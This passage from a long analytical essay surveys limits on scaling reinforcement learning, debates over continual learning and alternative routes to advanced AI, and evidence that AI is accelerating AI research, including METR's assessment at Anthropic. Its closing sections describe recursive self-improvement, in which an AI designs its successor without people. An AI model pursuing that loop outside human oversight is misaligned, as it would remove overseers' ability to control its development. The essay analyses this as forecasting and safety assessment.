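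Costs have fallen as this argument predicts, although smaller models and better hardware also contributed. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost, even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

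RL can also shorten thinking. When training Muse Spark, Meta penalised the model for thinking longer. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then solved the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by thinking longer again.

Distillation reduces the compute needed to use existing abilities, but developing new ones still takes a lot of compute because the model has to make long attempts at tasks. Without a reliable check, the developer also can't tell which attempts to copy. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps even when a model has learned them well, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

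### The supply of training tasks

The amount of RL computation depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the length of an attempt. Cheng and colleagues trained their models for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. Their main set had 48,000 problems, so each came up about twice. If computation increased a hundredfold with the same problems and answer lengths, each problem would come up more than 200 times.

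Most of those repetitions would be wasted on problems the model already solves. Khatri and colleagues found that permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time raised the performance ceiling. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder problems, and a stronger model uses up the easy ones sooner.

Scaling reinforcement learning also requires tasks in many fields, because training in one field doesn't reliably improve performance in others. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one improved while the other got worse.

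By a rough estimate, money probably won't be the main obstacle. If an expert earning $100 an hour takes ten hours to write and check a task, 50,000 tasks cost $50 million. If each takes a month of work, or 160 hours, they cost $800 million, which is still less than a tenth of the $10 billion training run that Anthropic's chief executive has projected. It may be harder to find enough qualified people and to make sure that the checks reward the right thing. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health data for Muse Spark alone.

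Developers can automate part of this work. Cursor attributes the gains in its Composer 2.5 model to more complex RL environments, more training and new methods. An environment is the software in which a model attempts a task, such as a copy of a code repository with its tests. Developers can also use existing environments to generate many variations of a task. Automation is most useful where a program can check the result, so it helps least in the fields with the fewest tasks.

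### Longer attempts and slower feedback

Reinforcement learning can use more computation on the same number of tasks if the tasks are longer. If an attempt grows from 10,000 tokens to a million, the same number of attempts takes at least 100 times as much computation. An attempt can be longer than the model's context, which is the amount of text it can process at once. For example, Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to summarise its work when the context runs out and continue from the summary.

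Time is a harder limit to get around. Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting with a system in which some chips continuously generate attempts while others update the model, and the updates can run up to eight steps ahead of the attempts. If eight updates could fit into each eight-hour attempt, 1,000 steps would take about six weeks instead of eleven months. If each attempt lasted a month, 1,000 steps would still take more than ten years, even with this saving.

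Faster chips would shorten the time a model spends writing, but not the wait for results from the outside world, such as those of a laboratory experiment. To shorten that wait, developers would need simulations or earlier signs of success, which are less reliable than the final result. More computation is therefore most useful for tasks that run entirely on computers and give quick results, including much of AI research but not the largest training experiments.

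### Chips, power and money around 2030

RL now takes up a large share of training computation, so its further growth depends on growth in the total. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Genewein and colleagues attribute this to a 2.5-fold annual rise in spending on hardware and a 1.5-fold annual rise in how much computation a dollar buys. If spending kept growing at that rate for another four years, it would be about 39 times as high.

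Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that in 2028 could train a model using 100 times as much computation as GPT-4. 80,000 Hours estimates that another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars. AI revenue might cover that, but only if it keeps growing at roughly its present rate, more than fivefold a year, for several more years.

Chip production is probably a tighter limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced production to phones. As AI chips took a larger share, their number could grow much faster than total production, just as RL grew faster than total training computation. AI chips now take up about half of TSMC's advanced production, so their share can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML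 to print circuits onto chips.

80,000 Hours thinks ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total computation would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year. A ninefold increase takes two years at the present rate of about threefold a year, but would take about five years at this slower rate.

Electricity would also become scarce. At current rates of chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would raise that to 40% or more. Companies could pay two or three times the present price, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, but new power plants take years to build and need permits and skilled workers.

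Ord's slope gives a rough idea of how this would affect RL. At about 15 points on a test like AIME for each tenfold increase, the 18-fold to 30-fold annual growth in the table at the start of this section corresponds to 19 to 22 points a year. Threefold growth corresponds to 7 points, and growth of 1.56 times to 3. These figures exclude gains from better methods. If better methods made RL three times as efficient every year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for AI training in general, they would add another 7 points a year. But researchers need computation to test new methods, so this contribution would probably shrink as well.

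All of these limits could rise. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and could invest much more if AI companies were earning trillions. But new chip factories and power plants take years to build, so extra investment in 2029 would add little to the supply of computation in 2030.

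## Routes that do not rest on imitating people

If computation grows more slowly after 2030, a method that learns more with less of it would become much more valuable. Several well-known researchers are trying to build one that doesn't start by copying human text, mainly because people keep learning for decades, while a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends.

### Learning on the job

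Dwarkesh Patel illustrates models' lack of continual learning with an analogy to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. In the analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong for the next beginner. Nobody could play Charlie Parker at the first attempt from such notes, however good they became, but notes are almost the only way a user can teach a language model.

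Many jobs depend on small local skills of this kind. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently examined slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses what makes the biologist useful. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next task will be different, and nobody would pay for a separate training run for each laboratory and task.

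Patel uses this to argue against people who expect powerful AI soon. Companies spend heavily on RL tasks that teach models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, powerful AI isn't close. But the training could still be worthwhile even if models will soon learn this way. Teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately, as Patel accepts for common tools, and companies also need something to sell this year. Their spending confirms that models don't yet learn well on the job, but it is poor evidence about when they will.

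In a reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the gap is a matter of degree. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles what RL does to a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but both weaknesses are shrinking. In mid-2025, he also thought models usually failed at long software tasks because they were confused or poor at acting independently, so the lack of learning wasn't yet the main problem.

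### Whether a model can imitate learning itself

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that the gap is a difference in kind. By "real" continual learning he means the sort of change AlphaZero undergoes over a million games, or a person between 15 and 35 while becoming an expert. The learner acquires new ways of thinking, builds on them, and can discover things that nobody has demonstrated. A 15-year-old given any set of notes would still need those twenty years of learning.

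Byrnes doubts that imitation can supply this ability, even though a perfect imitation of someone who learns would also learn. His example is a deep Q network, an RL program from 2013 that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. It starts with random parameters, and an update rule changes them as it plays, so it gets better over a million rounds. Byrnes imagines that researchers train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process, then freeze the transformer and let it continue playing. He expects it to imitate play at the levels it has seen, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that the original program never used.

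Byrnes's reason is that the two networks store their progress in different places. The Q network improves through millions of small changes to its parameters. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input text. An ideal imitator with unlimited computation could infer that a Q network had produced the moves and then run one, but a real transformer would have to contain a second learning algorithm and run it for millions of steps. Byrnes accepts that transformers can imitate a few steps of learning, and perhaps whatever a person can work out in a minute. But he argues that getting the result of millions of steps requires running them, and that a system that does this is no longer just imitating.

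A thought experiment about linear algebra extends the argument to language models. Suppose developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the training data, then put several textbooks on it into the finished model's context. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. A student might take weeks, but her brain changes as she reads, so she can come to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The model would have to rebuild all of these concepts within those layers every time it wrote a token. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to go beyond the material in the books, but nobody has run the experiment.

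One commenter on the essay replies that a model can escape the limit by writing down what its upper layers have worked out, so that its lower layers can read the result and start from there. RL could reward the model for writing explanations that help it later. Byrnes answers that such notes are only more textbook material, and that the books already contain good explanations. Taken strictly, his answer would also rule out the long arguments that reasoning models already build, in which later steps use earlier results. It is more convincing for concepts, because a model has to understand a concept to apply it somewhere new, whereas it can reuse a theorem without following its proof.

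Others object that the argument applies to transformers, not to imitation in general. A network with a large internal state that it keeps rewriting could, in principle, run a learning rule indefinitely. One commenter trained a small network of this type to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It was trained on runs of only 50 steps but kept learning until step 100. The network seems to have picked up a simple learning rule by imitation, although this task is much simpler than learning linear algebra. Byrnes doubts that anyone could train a version large enough to matter at a practical cost.

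Several published papers report that a transformer trained on recordings of RL agents learned how to learn. Byrnes thinks the transformers learned something easier. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat an opponent in a video game, and then beats it in five minutes, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. A fair test would cut off the recordings while the RL agent was still improving, then check whether the transformer went on to beat the agent's best score. Byrnes hasn't found a paper that shows this.

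He has proposed a similar test with AlphaZero. Researchers would stop its self-play at a chess rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, and train a transformer on the record of how it got there. The transformer, with its weights frozen, would then have to continue the improvement to 3,500. A player rated 3,500 would score about 99.7% against one rated 2,500, so the transformer would have to discover a lot about chess that isn't in its data.

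In reply, a critic suggested that a language model could write out AlphaZero's method as text. A Go board with an estimated value for each of its 361 points takes about 700 tokens. A model could write out 14 possible moves and 14 answers to each, or 196 positions, in about 140,000 tokens, which fits within the context window of a 2025 model. It would use these positions to correct its estimate for the original position, train on the correction, and move on. Byrnes does not dispute this, because training on the corrections changes the model's parameters, which makes the system a continual learner in his terms.

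The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. A frozen imitator probably can't become an expert in an unfamiliar field, but a language model that keeps training on its own results might. Byrnes doubts this too, since he thinks a closed group of language models could never invent useful concepts and train them into their own parameters. However, that claim is separate from the one about frozen imitators, and he has said that time will tell. It also matters less for some milestones, such as automating AI research. That field already has well-developed concepts, so a model might automate much of it without learning anything as foreign to it as linear algebra would be to a model that had never seen it.

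### Originating an idea and copying one

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says the gap lies in where a mind's ideas come from. A person can copy an idea or originate it, and can originate one that others have already had. A small child, for example, works out for herself what chairs are and only then attaches the word "chair" to the concept. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models don't learn this way, and regards the ability to originate ideas as what to look for in AGI. The growing list of tasks that models can do is weak evidence of that ability, because a system that copies from an enormous store of human ideas could also do many tasks.

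Demski accepts part of this. He had argued that models progressed from writing at roughly an elementary-school level (GPT-1) to a graduate level (Claude 3 Opus), so it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence for systems that learn from human data, and Demski agreed that the reply defeated his argument as stated.

Demski's better argument is that developers have already raised the limit twice. Pretraining alone can at best match what people write in large quantities. Human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and RLVR raises it again to whatever a program can check. A model that combined everything people know, step by step, could reach what Demski calls the deductive closure of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from it. He thinks models might go further by inferring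 general rules from examples. In one experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code. For example, a model that had seen only that 5, 5, 3 gives 3 and 9, 2, 7 gives 7 might state that the function returns the second-largest distinct value.

When Demski wrote this, models fell well short of those limits. They could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes when his questions differed from a textbook's. Their proofs often assumed what they were supposed to prove. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 show that models can overcome this weakness, at least with a very large search. But those proofs don't refute Benson-Tilsen, because a new proof can rely entirely on existing concepts.

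A participant in an earlier live debate between the two objected that Demski can suggest a fix for every shortcoming somebody names, but there may be many more that nobody has named. Demski answers that capability researchers can fail and try again, so they don't need a complete list in advance. This is a good reason to expect eventual success, but a weaker reason to expect it soon, because each unexpected shortcoming could delay them by a year.

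They also disagree about how fundamental the models' need for data is. Demski notes that larger models need less data, but the scaling law suggests that size alone won't close the gap with people. With Epoch AI's corrected constants, a model ten times the size of Chinchilla would reach the same loss with 28% of the text, and an infinitely large one would still need 13%, or about 190 billion tokens, which is far more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. His stronger example is the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers changed the design of small models, repeated the training data more often, and reached about GPT-2's level with roughly as much language as a person encounters. But GPT-2 is a low standard in 2026, and the same changes might save much less data in a frontier model.

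### How far continual learning had come by late 2026

In 2026, many products that seemed to remember their users relied on an agent that saved notes, instructions or summaries as text and reread them before its next task. This works well for facts but poorly for judgement. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session omitted the reason for the change.

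Some systems also changed their parameters. Cursor trained its coding model on real users' sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, had predicted a makeshift form of continual learning for early 2027, with companies fine-tuning a model on recent work every week and later every day. Cursor's updates were more frequent than that, but they covered only programming. They also improved a shared model rather than learning one customer's habits as a new employee would.

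Another approach stores a document's content directly in a language model's parameters. In Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI presented in February 2026, a second network reads the document and immediately produces a small set of extra parameters for the model. Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't count it as real continual learning, because the model gains information without learning a new way of thinking.

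Frequent training can overwrite parameters that older skills depend on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Without a clear reward, the developer also has to decide which parts of a session were worth learning from, because a system that trains on everything will learn its own mistakes. These difficulties help explain why the leading companies had not widely adopted frequent training.

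Progress is also hard to measure. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, points out that the usual tests measure how capable an agent is, but not how much it learns. He is designing benchmarks that measure learning, including what happens when the facts change partway through. A capable agent that remembers nothing from earlier tasks could score well on the usual tests and badly on these.

Patel predicted in December 2025 that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Cursor's updates fit the first part of this prediction. He expects progress to be gradual, as it was with models' ability to learn from examples in their context, which GPT-3 made famous and later models kept improving.

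### Reinforcement learning from the agent's own experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argued for this route in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They think human data can't take AI far beyond what people already know, so agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

Such an agent receives a continuous stream of observations instead of a collection of documents. It acts, observes the result, receives a reward and updates its parameters, and can keep doing so for years. The reward should come from something measurable in the world rather than a person's opinion of the answer. For example, a health agent might follow someone's sleep through a wearable device for months, try different advice, and learn from the changes it measures. In RLVR, by contrast, people prepare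 the tasks in advance, and learning normally stops when the developer releases the model.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and intends to reach superintelligence through RL (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It has also arranged to use Google Cloud's Vera Rubin chips to build what it calls "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). A route that gives up human text can therefore still use large-scale computation.

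Sutton wants to use far less of it. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's company Keen to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder at Oak Lab say they are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to keep changing.

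Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm. The algorithm addresses a related fault, in which a network that trains on one task after another gradually loses its ability to learn. It keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values, so the network always has fresh ones. But keeping the ability to learn is different from keeping old knowledge, and Sutton's claim still needs to be demonstrated on a large model doing varied work.

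AlphaZero remains the best evidence for this route, but it learned games with exact rules, a fast simulator and a clear winner. Three of Ineffable's new hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which could beat top human players at the much messier video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar is one of the team's most impressive results, but it is poor evidence for learning without imitation, because it first trained on recordings of human games and then improved through RL, the same sequence that language models use.

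Without imitation, an agent also has difficulty achieving its first success on a hard task. It needs easier goals that lead towards the difficult ones, and nobody knows how to provide these for the full range of human work. Slow feedback, which already limits RL on long tasks, would be an obstacle here too, because an agent can't gain real-world experience faster than events happen. Simulators would help, but if the big world hypothesis is correct, they leave out much of what an agent most needs to learn.

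### Learning algorithms modelled on the brain

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm similar to the brain's. Such a system would start with random parameters, learn from experience as a child does, and have built-in drives that determine what it finds rewarding. It would learn to predict what will happen and use those predictions to choose actions. This approach is also a form of RL, but it focuses on finding the algorithm that lets people learn so well.

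The case for this route rests on the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Byrnes describes it as a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Its design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specifies the rest of the body. The same design let people invent farming, mathematics and computers, none of which existed when it evolved. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that language models don't have it.

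Nobody has yet built anything useful this way. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do, and the accompanying simulations are toy models. No large company leads this route. Byrnes expects the important progress to come from researchers who test small models and publish their ideas.

Byrnes's critics doubt that a short genome implies an algorithm that people can find easily. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years, and a compact design can still be very hard to guess. Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience, thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. Several other network designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that data and computation matter more than the design. Byrnes can reply that these networks learn to predict text, so they may all lack whatever the transformer lacks.

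Byrnes has also had to explain why nobody has found the algorithm despite the rewards for doing so. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve despite a million-dollar prize, but which might still have had an elegant solution. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it. A more elegant proof may exist, but the example now supports Byrnes less well, because a system built with the existing recipe helped to find the proof.

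Byrnes thinks a system with human ability and speed could run on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 FLOP per second, could do this in 23 days at full speed.

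The memory estimate is also low. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, but holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a gaming graphics card. To learn that much in 20 years, a person awake for 16 hours a day would have to store about 240 new bits every second. If a computer needed one byte per synapse, it would need 100 terabytes, or 8,000 times as much.

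Even if Byrnes's estimate is far too low, computation would not be the obstacle. Greenblatt, in his reply to Patel, puts a human lifetime of learning at perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 15 times Byrnes's figure for training but less than a sixtieth of what GPT-4 used. The algorithm is still missing, and cheap hardware helps with discovering it only by letting more people try.

If somebody does discover it, Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research, and no more than two years. A system that reached human-level understanding through its own learning could continue past it with more time and computation, as AlphaZero did in chess. The analogy assumes that no other obstacle lies just above the human level. Chess had none because its rules give a correct result at every level of play, but a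 system trying to improve a company or a scientific theory would still have to wait for real-world results.

### Predictive world models

Yann LeCun objects to token prediction itself. In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, The Decoder reports, he argued that predicting the next token works for language because there are a limited number of tokens, so a model can give each one a probability. A model can't do this for every possible next frame of a video. In his view, attempts to predict every pixel of a video have failed for 20 years because most of the detail is unpredictable and unimportant.

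LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a video shows somebody pushing a cup towards the edge of a table. One network turns the visible part of the video into a representation, a list of numbers that should capture what matters. Another network does the same for the part that comes next. A third, the predictor, predicts the second representation from the first. Training brings the prediction closer to the actual representation, so the system can learn that the cup will fall without predicting every reflection on its surface. The designers also have to prevent the networks from giving every video the same representation, which would make every prediction trivially perfect.

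Once a system can predict the results of actions, it can plan. A robot would predict the state of the world after each of several possible movements and choose the one that brings it closest to its goal. In 2025, LeCun's colleagues at Meta demonstrated this with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it hadn't seen. These tasks are still far simpler than running a household or a research project.

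LeCun supports his case by comparing a language model with a child. He estimates that a large model is trained on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data, 10^14 bytes, mostly through the eyes, and understands gravity and object permanence much better than the model does. The reported figures are not quite consistent. At 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve, a child awake for 12 hours a day would take in 10^14 bytes in about four months, so the total by age four should be roughly ten times higher. A larger total would weaken the claim that children learn from as little data as the model, but it would strengthen the claim that text leaves out most of what they perceive.

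Raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, however, since one moment of video usually looks much like the next. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence, so vision can't be essential. Brown replied to LeCun that language models already solved olympiad problems absent from their training data, and that he saw no sign of progress levelling off. Mathematical results from 2026 have strengthened Brown's argument, but they have much less bearing on LeCun's complaint that no robot can clear a dinner table.

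How much that complaint matters depends on the milestone. An AI could do AI research, or nearly any job that people do on a computer, without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun would answer that any planning requires a model of the world, but language models have become much better at long computer tasks without the kind of world model he proposes. His case is stronger for physical work, where less of the relevant knowledge is written down.

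In November 2025, after twelve years at Meta, LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company to develop what he calls Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). The programme has yet to show that learning from video produces the kind of abstract knowledge that language models get from text, or that its systems can plan months ahead rather than seconds.

### How the routes compare

| | Main source of learning | Computation | Maturity in late 2026 | Speed once it works |
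|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then RL | Human text, then checked tasks | Very large and growing | In use by more than a billion people | Steady gains with each round of training |
| RL from experience | The agent's own actions | Large for Ineffable, very small as Oak Lab's goal | Superhuman in games | Fast in simulators, slow where results take months |
| Brain-like algorithms | Experience and built-in drives | Very small, in Byrnes's estimate | Theories and toy models | Superintelligence within two years, in Byrnes's estimate |
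| World models | Video and other sensor data | Moderate so far, probably large at full scale | Simple robot tasks | Probably gradual, with larger training runs |

The recipe is further ahead in maturity than the table shows. Companies that use it already have the chips, the data suppliers, the customers and thousands of engineers who know which details matter. A rival method has to outperform a leading language model at something before many people will pay for it, and the leading models keep improving. But a new method could reuse the chips and much of the software, which the first language models had to wait for. Getting from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about five years without that advantage.

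The alternatives would also be harder to anticipate. Larger training runs leave signs such as data centres and chip orders, and several companies usually reach similar results within months. If Byrnes is right about how much computation is needed, a small group could make the decisive advance with equipment that many universities can afford. Sutton's goal of 20 watts also suggests modest hardware needs, while Ineffable's use of cloud chips suggests that Silver expects to need much more computation.

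### Systems that start from a language model

A developer who wanted an agent to learn from experience would have a strong reason to start with a language model. It can already follow instructions and complete many tasks, so the agent would have some early successes to learn from. The agent could then keep learning from its own work, and a world model could help it predict the effects of a robot's movements. Such a system would use ideas from every route in the table.

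Patel describes one version, which came out of a conversation with Millidge. Many copies of a model would do different jobs and learn from them, and the company would regularly combine what they learned into a central model. The methods would be familiar, since distillation and RL already do most of this. But after a few years, most of the system's knowledge of accounting or chip design might come from its own work rather than from human text.

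Like a model that retrains every night on its own work, this could count as either the existing recipe or a new method. One way to decide is to ask what would happen if the developers left out the human text. AlphaZero would work just as well, because it was trained without any. Cursor's coding model would lose nearly all of its ability, however much it had learned from its users. A system that needs human text to get started but could rebuild most of its later knowledge from experience would fall between the two.

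## How automated AI research could shorten every route

The alternatives to the recipe still lack a method that works well outside games and simple robot tasks, and the recipe itself relies on growth in computation that will probably slow around 2030. Many forecasts of short timelines rely on automated AI research to overcome both problems. On this view, models trained by imitation and RL only have to speed up AI research enough to improve the recipe or find its successor, rather than do every job. If fundamental advances normally come once a decade, doing research twice as fast would bring the next one in about five years, and doing it five times as fast would bring it in two.

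### The loop and what can damp it

Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same computation. Those models can do more of the research, which leads to better algorithms sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the endpoint of this process, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* that his median guess is four or five years of AI progress in a single year once AI matches the best human experts at AI research. Five years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and Mythos 5, which took over 1,000 times as much computation to train. To close that gap in one year with only GPT-3's computation, researchers would have had to find every algorithmic improvement made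 since GPT-3, plus enough others to make up for the missing computation.

Ideas also need testing, which requires chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computation for their experiments matter equally. In this model, if computation stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so four times the labour only doubles the pace.

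A small example shows how much depends on this. Call the progress that used to take a year one step, and suppose that every step makes AI useful enough to multiply the effective labour by four. Staff and chips grow no faster than before. The table gives the number of months each step takes:

| Assumption | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 12 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
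| Labour and experiments matter equally | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The same, and each step is 1.5 times as hard as the last | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| The same, but each step is 2.5 times as hard as the last | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

Progress accelerates as long as the gain from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the last row, the difficulty outweighs the gain and progress slows down, but without AI's help it would slow far more, and the fourth step would take over 15 years. Taken literally, the first three rows imply unlimited progress within 16, 24 and 48 months, so some other limit would have to set in eventually. Nobody has good measurements of either the fourfold gain or the growth in difficulty.

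Work that AI doesn't speed up is another bottleneck. Faster coding, for example, helps an engineer less if she spends half her time on other things. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can follow up. Designing a three-month training run more quickly also doesn't shorten the run itself.

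The loop would therefore shorten some routes more than others. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm needs very little computation, experiments on it need little too, and the scarce resource is people who can think of the right experiments. That is close to the first row of the table. Agents that learn from real-world experience would gain less, because extra researchers can't make a patient's sleep data arrive sooner. The recipe would fall somewhere in between, since small experiments are quick but the largest training runs aren't.

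### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that the loop has begun. Its evaluators worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, and their combined time equaled about two and a half full-time positions, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

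The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

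*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI mostly assists researchers and can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Globaia quotes researchers who see "signs of life".

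Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration. This finding matters most for the table above, but it is also one of the hardest to evaluate from outside.

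Only the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models show that the faster pace of progress has persisted. Mowshowitz notes that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. One unusually good pretraining run could cause a single jump, whereas a feedback loop should produce a lasting increase in pace.

The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures dominated by programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration. Still, we would expect this pattern if developers were getting faster mainly at improving abilities they can check.

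Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

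Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers, because progress comes from training computation as well as from their algorithms. If each normally supplies half, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Under the square-root rule, tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If overall progress rises by the lower estimate of 1.4 times, the same calculation gives a factor of about 3 before that last adjustment.

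Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve some suspicion. In March, the median estimate among 130 research employees was about four times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, Redwood Research judged a fourfold speed-up of all employees' work very unlikely. METR's assessment makes large gains more believable, but the tenfold figure comes from a model with guessed parameters.

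### How much work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI carries out, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

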